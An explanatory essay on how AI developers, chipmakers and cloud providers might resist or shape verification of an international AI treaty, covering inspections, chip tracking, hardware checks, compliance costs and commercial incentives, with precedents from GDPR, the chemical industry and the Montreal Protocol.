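# How AI Developers, Chipmakers and Cloud Providers Might Resist or Shape Treaty Verification

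## What is treaty verification for AI, and which companies would it reach?

Treaty verification is how the parties to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping it. In the best-known example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit reactors and fuel plants, compare the nuclear material they find with what the host government has declared, and report discrepancies. Researchers have proposed similar checks for a future agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such an agreement would bind governments, but companies own most of what inspectors would need to see: the chips, the buildings that house them and the software that runs on them.

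Definitions of verification vary slightly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. The second definition is more useful here because confidence comes in degrees, and a government has to decide how much is enough.

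States want verification because two states that both prefer mutual restraint to a race may still race if neither can see whether the other is holding back. Harack's team points to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of possible deals and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

### What an agreement might limit

Developers train a modern AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to process data for weeks or months and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Most verification proposals start with chips because they are physical objects, which makes them harder to copy or hide than data and algorithms.

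One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction on the present course. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the field's common unit, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable without more chips. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times the maximum training computation the agreement would allow.

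A treaty could also set milder rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that each frontier model be tested for how much it helps in making weapons of mass destruction, and that any unmanageable risk be dealt with before wide release. The difference is large for a company, because a testing rule concerns the model itself, while a limit on chips mostly concerns the company's buildings. Some rules would also be harder to verify than others. Harack's team judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort, and that detailed limits on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

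### One check, step by step

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s, under an agreement that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The operator first hands over its records. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists those that inspectors would want under American export controls: an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. The inspectors then visit, check the number of chips against the declaration, read the serial numbers on a random sample and test whether the machines work. Scher and Thiergart would also have them install cameras, so that chips cannot be removed unnoticed.

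One criminal case illustrates why inspectors might need to probe the machines. A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that inspectors were shown dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

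Even an accurate count of chips shows only what the site could have run. To find out what it did run, Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator keep a registry of what its chips were doing. The verifier would test the registry, for instance by re-running part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator and verifier would then work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a violation.

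If each chip at a 10,000-chip site sustains about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site can complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in just under three days. That run would use about 700,000 of the 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. To rule it out, the verifier must account for more than 90% of the month's chip time, or about 97% of three months' chip time if a cheat could spread the run over that period. A cheat might also split the run between sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become easy, so their scheme covers small data centres as well as large ones.

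Inspectors will find gaps, many with innocent causes such as a failed machine, a logging fault or a customer whose work is secret. They would ask for more records, interview engineers and re-run more jobs, then refer whatever they could not resolve to the governments. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. A cloud company that refused access only to protect a client might therefore make its government appear to be violating the treaty.

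### Remote observation, inspection and hardware

All of that applies to sites the state has declared. Finding undeclared sites depends mainly on remote observation, meaning whatever a state can do without the other's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes satellite and infrared images, power consumption, customs data and financial records. The main limit is the size of the facility. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The same paper reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch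 could assign 15.7 million of those chips to an owning company, so commercial information covers many more chips than satellite images do.

On-site inspection requires consent and takes two forms, which would affect companies very differently. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site, made without an accusation. A challenge inspection is a visit that one party demands because it suspects another of a violation. It may happen at short notice and at an undeclared site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a challenge inspection and the inspected member cannot refuse, but Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has yet demanded one.

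In either form, the host may have secrets on the premises unrelated to the treaty. The usual compromise is managed access, which lets the host shield sensitive items but requires it to answer the inspectors' question by other means, so that it cannot use secrecy simply to refuse. In a data centre, the operator might cover its network layout and switch off the screens while the inspectors choose which racks to open. If it will not show a customer's logs, it has to offer other evidence, perhaps power readings for the same hours.

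Inspection is expensive and intrusive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for high-risk cases, but it could start now. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. The less inspectors can verify through hardware, therefore, the more time they will spend inside company facilities.

Checks built into hardware are supposed to reduce that burden. Location verification, for example, can work by timing a chip's replies to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. In remote attestation, the hardware issues a signed statement of what software it is running. Baker and colleagues also describe devices outside the chip, such as power sensors and taps on the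 cables between chips, some of which operators could fit to existing machines.

Most of the technology for verifying an AI treaty is unfinished. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and found that those a treaty most needs, such as meters inside the chip and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are already usable. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Throughout that time, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors, records and people. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology but depend on employees being willing to talk.

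### Which companies hold what

| Role | Examples | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Chip designs, built-in software and security features, sales records |
| Hyperscalers (the few very large cloud companies) | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Data centres, most AI chips, billing and usage records |
| Neoclouds (newer, smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips) | CoreWeave | Chips, customer records |
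| Frontier developers (firms that train models at or near the most capable level) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX | Model weights, training code, knowledge of what each run was for |

The table lists the chip designers that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Epoch counts Meta as a hyperscaler because of the size of its data centres, although it lists no cloud division for the company.) Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. On these figures, an agreement between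 the US and China would open far more American than Chinese corporate property to inspection, and American firms would probably point this out.

The companies that use AI chips are not always the ones that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million, and both companies owned very little of it. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A check on one of OpenAI's training runs would therefore take place in another company's data center. The cloud provider could supply serial numbers and chip-hours, but only OpenAI could explain the code. A third company may also be involved, since Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip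 Owners*.

Several firms appear in more than one row of the table. Google designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else, trains frontier models and rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A treaty might make it at once an inspected party, the supplier of hardware that inspectors rely on, and the keeper of records about a rival. Amazon's position is similar, though its models are less advanced. SpaceX trains models and has begun to rent spare capacity to Anthropic and Google.

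Further up the supply chain, there are very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement that tracked every new chip would begin in these companies' factories. If it also restricted research into better chips, Scher would seek help from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which make the software that engineers use to design chips.

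### Why firms matter when only states sign

A government that joins a treaty can pass a law requiring companies to admit inspectors, but building the competence to inspect is harder. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces chip export controls, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. They conclude that the most workable checks rely on private firms working alongside the agency. Hardware checks depend on industry even more, since Wasil and colleagues define them as methods that require agreements with the major manufacturers. Baker and colleagues suggest running trials as voluntary pilot programmes with companies.

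Companies also start to influence verification before any rules exist. Negotiators are unlikely to know which line of a usage log would expose a customer, or how long a rack can stay open before a training run fails, so they ask the companies, as governments asked chemical manufacturers while drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention. These companies worry about secrets, downtime and lost business, but their answers are often technically correct, so a large part of the difficulty is separating self-interest from sound technical advice.

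### What domestic disputes can show

No AI treaty with inspections exists, and none appears close. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They are to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,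 2026). No announced part of these understandings lets inspectors into data centres.

Evidence about how companies would behave therefore has to come from older treaties in other industries and from domestic fights over chip tracking, cloud reporting and audits. The domestic fights are good evidence of which records firms already keep, what they call secret and what they say compliance costs. For instance, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on large training runs and computing clusters until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, but nobody has tested whether the reports would be accurate if a firm were determined to mislead.

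The same fights are a weaker guide to companies' attitudes to a treaty, because they could understate or overstate resistance. Firms that tolerate inspectors who answer to their own government might resist treaty inspectors much harder, since those may answer partly to a rival power. On the other hand, some of today's opponents might accept a treaty because it would also bind their foreign competitors, which domestic rules leave alone.

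The opponent also changes under a treaty. Domestically, the state checks a company that it can fine or prosecute, but under a treaty the state may be helping the company hide something. Scher and Thiergart design their checks against a well-resourced government that wants to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald regard export controls as a chance to test methods for later agreements. This is reasonable for procedures and equipment, provided that somebody also tests them against an adversary with a government's resources.

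## What could AI companies lose from verification?

An agreement could hurt a company through its rules and through the checks on them. If a treaty banned large training runs, frontier developers would lose those runs even if no inspector ever visited. Scher guesses that a ban on frontier AI research would shrink the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, which would probably hurt a developer more than any inspection. But checks also burden companies, even when the rule is mild, such as a duty to test models before release, and part of that burden would fall on companies that the rule hardly affects.

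### Leaked secrets

Frontier developers have the most to lose from a leak. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and anyone who learns the training methods can build something similar without paying for the failed experiments. Cloud companies and chip designers have different secrets, such as how to connect tens of thousands of chips or how the chips work. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) says companies are reluctant to disclose information because they fear competitors will learn the core insights behind their advantage.

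How much companies risk depends on what inspectors ask for. Baker and colleagues consider a declaration of who owns which chips much less sensitive than a declaration of what the chips did, because competitors could do little directly with ownership data. In their scheme, the latter would include the weights and algorithms. When OpenAI rents a cluster from Microsoft, Microsoft could therefore disclose its chip inventory without much worry while OpenAI resisted disclosing records of the jobs it ran.

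Some developers object to disclosing far less than verification might require. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was challenging a California law that makes developers publish high-level information about their training data. The company argues that the law exposes its trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*).

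### Equipment, staff and idle chips

Hyperscalers and neoclouds own most of the chips, so they would pay most of the equipment costs. The largest figure, from Baker and colleagues, is $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s at $30,000 each if the security features in existing chips proved too weak for verification. Data centres replace their chips every few years anyway, so a gradual switch would cost much less.

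Sensors and cable taps outside the chip are cheaper, but precise checks might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per server rack would be enough if the verifier accepted larger errors. Taps also create a security problem, because they can read traffic only if the operator leaves it unencrypted or shares the key. Harack and colleagues think companies and governments could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new features inside chips. But they think full-scale verification would need at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps a few years.

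Verification would burden staff mainly at AI developers. Scher lists checks that include full-time auditors inside the company, monitoring software on work devices, automated review of all research code, and review of papers before publication. Every American nuclear power plant has had resident inspectors since 1978, but outsiders overseeing the monitoring of researchers' laptops would be new, and some researchers might prefer to work elsewhere.

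Inspections could also leave chips idle. Baker's team lists temporarily pausing a computing cluster as one step a verifier might demand after ambiguous findings. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a one-day pause at a site with 10,000 of them costs $480,000 in rent. Whether the cloud company or its customer pays would depend on their contract, and few existing contracts are likely to mention treaty inspectors.

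### Slower releases

A frontier developer gains much of its advantage from a new model in the few months before competitors match it. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told American officials it believed it was four to six months ahead. The Washington Times (2025) reports that DeepSeek caught up five months later. A verification check that delayed the release by one month would have used up a fifth of that five-month lead.

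If a verification check delays every competitor by a month, the leading company keeps most of its lead and loses only a month's revenue from its new model. A company delayed alone could lose more of its lead, which is why experts cited by Fortune (2026) say that no company can credibly slow down alone. Developers without a lead to protect would lose least.

The US government has so far spared developers this burden. Koonin's essay on AI regulation describes an executive order of June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily share models with federal evaluators. By its terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory approval before release. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

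### Foreign customers and old records

Chip designers and cloud companies could lose foreign buyers, who may distrust a product that sends information to someone else. Nvidia has already had to answer Chinese regulators' questions about the security of its chips. Developers could lose customers for similar reasons. Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that even major American companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. The prospect of foreign inspectors on the premises will not win back customers who already avoid an American developer's servers. A treaty that covered every large data centre would leave these customers fewer alternatives, though they could still run a small model in a facility below the threshold.

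Verification also creates records that could be used against developers and cloud companies later. It requires a company to keep logs, declare what it trained and, in one of Scher's proposals, have at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research is under way. A domestic regulator or someone suing the company could ask for the same files. A copyright holder, for instance, would want an authenticated list of training data, which the treaty would forbid the company to delete.

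Confidentiality clauses would only partly protect companies. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, obliges the International Atomic Energy Agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". This obligation binds only the agency. A national court could still order a company to produce its own copy of the information, so the company would also want protection in domestic law.

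### Transparency against security

Harack and colleagues treat these potential losses as part of a wider trade-off. The verifier needs enough information to judge compliance, while the inspected state wants to withhold anything that would make it less secure if revealed. They mainly discuss states but note that companies face a similar choice. The difficulty of that choice depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information the check reveals, and how much the other side could find out by itself. The trade-off disappears if a check reveals only whether the inspected party is complying, or if spies would already have learned everything the inspectors might see.

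Disputes over this trade-off can prevent an agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that inspections offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage. The talks failed, partly for other reasons, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests, which required inspectors to verify.

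Companies have another reason to worry because governments may not defend commercial secrets as hard as military ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that negotiators faced pressure to protect commercial secrets, limit costs and keep national industries competitive, among many other demands. Baker's team adds that preventing leaks of trade secrets has historically mattered less than preventing those that threaten security. A government that badly wanted a treaty might give up some of a developer's privacy to get it.

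Baker and colleagues propose running tests that use companies' secrets without revealing them to the tester. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, allows two parties to run an agreed program on private data and learn only the result. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried this on a small scale. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it if the United States or China, the two states a treaty would most need to include, tried hard to break it.

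Daley also argues that harmless-looking data can become revealing later, when the other side has better tools for analysing it. For example, a series of usage reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A company that expects this will offer less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

### An example with invented numbers

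Suppose a frontier developer would lose $10 billion if its main training methods reached a rival. The figures in this example are invented. Under intrusive inspection, outsiders read the developer's code and logs directly. Under managed access, the developer builds a sealed room where tests run on the secret material, and only the results leave the room.

| | Intrusive inspection | Managed access |
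|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of a leak through inspection | 5% | 1% |
| Expected leak loss (chance × $10 billion) | $500 million | $100 million |
| Yearly compliance cost | $50 million | $150 million |
| Total | $550 million | $250 million |

Managed access is much cheaper overall in this example, even though it costs three times as much to run. Doubling both compliance costs would not change which option is cheaper. The result depends mostly on the assumed 5% chance of a leak under intrusive inspection. If that chance were below 2%, intrusive inspection would be cheaper. An accountant could estimate the compliance costs reasonably well, but nobody has inspected a frontier developer under a treaty, so one expert could defend a 1% chance of a leak and another 10%.

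The totals also depend on how much a company's secrets are worth. A cloud company worried only about its cluster design might value its secrets at $500 million rather than $10 billion, which would bring the totals to $75 million for intrusive inspection and $155 million for managed access. It would then prefer intrusive inspection, even though its tenant would want to avoid it, unless it expected tenants to leave as a result.

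### How much would inspectors add to existing leaks?

AI companies already leak information, so they should focus on the risk that inspectors would add. The table instead counts every leak through inspectors as a new loss. Lohn describes Chinese efforts to recruit or coerce researchers, a long record of cyber theft from American companies, and a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026. He also points out that many AI developers are young companies with little experience of serious espionage. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading chip design information.

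Competitors can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. Just Security reports that the campaigns revealed in February 2026 relied on fraudulent accounts, and that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability the copying yielded.

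Suppose that, in the example, there is already a 50% chance each year that the same methods reach the same rival by another route. If the risks are independent and a second leak does no further harm, a leak through inspectors causes a loss only when the secret would otherwise have stayed safe, which is half the time. The totals fall to $300 million for intrusive inspection and $200 million for managed access. Intrusive inspection becomes the cheaper option once the existing chance of a leak passes 75%.

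This argument is good for ideas, which spread whenever researchers change jobs, but weaker for model weights. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without revealing its weights, and a departing employee who remembers a training trick cannot remember billions of numbers. A developer could reasonably accept inspectors who might overhear its methods while refusing them access to the weights.

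### Inspectors with a rival state behind them

The added-risk argument also assumes that all leaks reach the same recipients. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic takes ideas to an American competitor, whereas an inspector might take them to a foreign government, which could pass them to its own companies or armed forces. Neutral inspectors might not prevent this. The international inspection body in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China all the information it received, including inspection results.

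Inspectors could also learn things that a hacker would miss, because they can ask engineers to explain what is in the files. Lohn notes that stolen blueprints are worth less than the knowledge needed to use them. As a compromise, Baker's team suggests that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Companies might trust these interviewers more, although the office would still report to a rival government.

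AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the boldest case for accepting this risk. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. It says that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so sharing the logs would need no new technology. It also argues that inspection would leak little extra information, because staff already move between companies, post breakthroughs on internal chat and can be bribed or coerced, and because states can use hacking to get information they cannot buy.

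The proposal is convincing on feasibility, but its claim about secrets is much weaker. That claim holds only if the chance of a leak to a rival state is already very high, and the article offers no measurement of it. Companies can also lower that chance by improving their security, which would make inspectors responsible for a larger share of the remaining risk. Read-only access protects a company against sabotage but does little to protect its secrets, because anyone who reads a training method has learned it.

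Daley, writing two weeks later, wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the other side collected and kept. That standard would rule out whole-lab inspection, though he does not mention it. He writes that whether anyone can meet the standard against a hostile state "remains conjecture".

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes equipment that companies could add to existing data centres. *If you can't trust then verify* explains that weights and user data would enter a sealed room on the site, computers belonging to both sides would re-run a random sample of jobs, and only a signed verdict would leave. If 300 random checks found nothing wrong, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 1% of the traffic broke the rules. The design suits finished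 models answering users better than it suits training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

None of these checks is ready yet. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that no known prototype meets the requirements for slowing training substantially through checks on running models, such as accounting for more than 95% of computation. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes tests by another company, Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures.

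For now, governments can either accept inspections that expose secrets or wait for methods that might not. A developer that fears leaks has an honest reason to ask them to wait, but a developer that wants no treaty would make the same request. Governments could get some evidence of a developer's motive by asking it to lend its own racks and engineers to pilots of the new methods.

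## What could AI companies gain from verification?

A developer has more reason to lend its racks and engineers to a verification pilot if it expects working checks to help its business. The checks could help by proving that rivals are also holding back, costing rivals more than they cost the developer, heading off a stricter rule, or creating demand for something the developer sells. Nobody has measured these gains under an AI treaty. The best evidence comes from a European privacy law and the chemical industry.

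### Proof that rivals are holding back

Some frontier developers might prefer to slow down, because they worry about safety or because racing is expensive, but only if their competitors do too. Anthropic has made a conditional pledge of this sort. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side would cooperate if it were confident that the other would. The table shows an example with invented payoffs, with the firm's payoff first in each cell and its rival's second.

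| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm slows down | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| Firm keeps racing | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both firms do best if both slow down, which is worth 10 to each. But suppose both have promised to slow down, and one firm sees only an even chance that its rival will keep the promise. Slowing down is then worth 5 to that firm on average (half of 10), while racing is worth 6 (half of 8 plus half of 4), so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and each gets 4 instead of 10.

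Inspectors who catch 80% of secret racing early enough for the other firm to respond would change the firm's best choice, even if it trusted its rival no more than before. If a cheat who is caught gets 5 and the firm it deceived gets 3, slowing down is worth 6.2, because the firm would usually receive a warning in time. Racing is worth only 4.8, because the inspectors would probably catch the firm. With these payoffs, any detection rate above a third makes slowing down the better choice.

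Firms that expect a huge prize for winning alone need better checks. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 8, then without inspections a firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, and the detection rate needed to change its mind would rise to 60%. Checks also need to be fast, because a large site could finish a forbidden training run within days. An inspector who visits once a month might discover the violation too late for the deceived firm to do much about it.

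### Costs that weigh more on rivals

A company can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) models a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Raising rivals' costs is easier than selling at a loss to bankrupt them, since the dominant firm need not sacrifice profit first and its rivals need not go out of business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

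Suppose a treaty requires equipment and staff that add 20 cents to a neocloud's hourly cost of renting out an H100, but only 5 cents to a hyperscaler's. If rents rise by 10 cents, the hyperscaler earns an extra 5 cents an hour, or about $440 million a year on a million chips in constant use. How far rents rise depends largely on customers. If they would rather use less computing than pay more, rents might rise by only 2 cents, and the hyperscaler would lose 3 cents an hour.

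Some of the costs of verification would hardly depend on a company's size. Large or small, it might need lawyers, staff with security clearance and a sealed room for tests. Here is how one fixed bill of $20 million a year would weigh on two companies:

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $200 million |
| Compliance bill | $20 million | $20 million |
| Bill as a share of revenue | 0.04% | 10% |

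Relative to revenue, the bill is 250 times larger for the small company and would wipe out a 10% profit margin. But Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concerns variable costs, which grow with each unit a company sells. Unlike the 20 cents an hour, a fixed bill gives a small company that stays in business no reason to charge more for an extra hour of computing, so the large company benefits mainly if some small competitors close or new ones never start.

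Governments could avoid much of this by exempting small companies or paying for their inspections. At sums like these, paying is probably better, because a cheater could split a forbidden training run between exempt sites.

 

The best evidence on how a costly rule affects competition comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began enforcing in May 2018. Websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement, and the law made it riskier to share visitors' data with them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018, using software that recorded which vendors a visitor from France would encounter. One week after enforcement began, the sites had 15% fewer links to vendors, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated.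 Sites tended to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

By the end of 2018 both overall measures had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the short-run figures, because vendor use was already growing before the law and they had no clean control group for the longer period. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so weak enforcement may partly explain why the effect faded. Treaty inspectors would presumably be stricter, so the large companies' advantage could last longer.

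The GDPR study also suggests that large companies can benefit even if compliance costs them as much as everyone else. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have considered the big ones legally safer. A developer deciding where to train a model might similarly prefer a cloud company whose sites had already passed inspection.

### Accepting a mild rule to prevent a strict one

Companies sometimes accept or offer a mild rule to prevent a stricter one, which is called pre-emption. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between companies and consumers, in which consumers have to spend money on organising before they can win a law. Companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily improving so much that the further improvement from a law would not justify that spending.

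For example, suppose that a strict law would be worth $60 million to campaigners and cost the industry $100 million, and that a successful campaign costs $25 million. The industry voluntarily adopts a weaker measure, which costs it $35 million and is worth $40 million to the campaigners. Winning the strict law would now gain the campaigners only another $20 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign. The industry saves $65 million. The campaigners are better off too, because winning the law would have left them with only $35 million after paying for the campaign.

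Some evidence suggests that companies make voluntary concessions to avoid stricter rules. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat. AI companies might similarly offer to declare their chips in the hope that governments would stop asking to read their code.

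The campaigners in the example benefit only if the industry does what it promised. Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry started in 1989, shows what can happen when nobody checks. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, particularly after the accident at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association, which originally existed to protect its members from harmful regulation, required all of them to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no targets for pollution, members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

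*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used a federal inventory of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same sector. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the self-regulation program, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some of the estimates members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox caution that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

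The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme may have helped indirectly. King and Lenox suggest it could have drawn attention to companies outside it. Still, outsiders could learn little from membership about how clean a company was. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need outside pressure and impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

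If every company reports on itself, a careful AI developer looks much the same as a careless one that fills in the same forms. The careful developer therefore has a reason to want outside inspectors, even if its main aim is to avoid a stricter rule.

### New products and access to markets

Regulation creates demand for products and services that help companies comply. After the GDPR took effect, websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled, according to Johnson and colleagues. An AI treaty could similarly increase demand for sensors, secure racks and auditing software. Chip designers could gain far more. If data centres had to replace their H100s, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion, most of that money would go to whichever designers sold the new chips.

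Verification might also open markets that governments now close. A government that blocks chip exports because it fears misuse could allow some of them if it could reliably check where the chips were and what they were doing. A treaty could also restrict trade with countries that stayed outside it, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol did when it limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, describes restrictions on trading the chemicals with non-members and a threat to ban products made with them. If an AI treaty treated chips this way, companies in member states would keep their suppliers and customers, while companies elsewhere could lose both.

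### Why DuPont backed the ozone treaty

DuPont, an American chemical company, stood to gain in all four ways from the Montreal Protocol. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and sprays. It had resisted regulation since 1974, when two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy ozone. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, and *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) credits it with single-handedly breaking up the industry's united opposition.

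*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that profit had a lot to do with DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs. CFCs had become a poor business. In the late 1970s the United States had banned them in most sprays while European governments had not, which cost American producers an estimated 20% of the world market. A treaty would bind European producers too, and DuPont supported it only with assurances that they would gain no advantage from it. DuPont also expected strict American regulation if the industry did nothing. The treaty required a 50% cut by the end of the century, which suited DuPont better than the complete phase-out within ten years that American regulators wanted.

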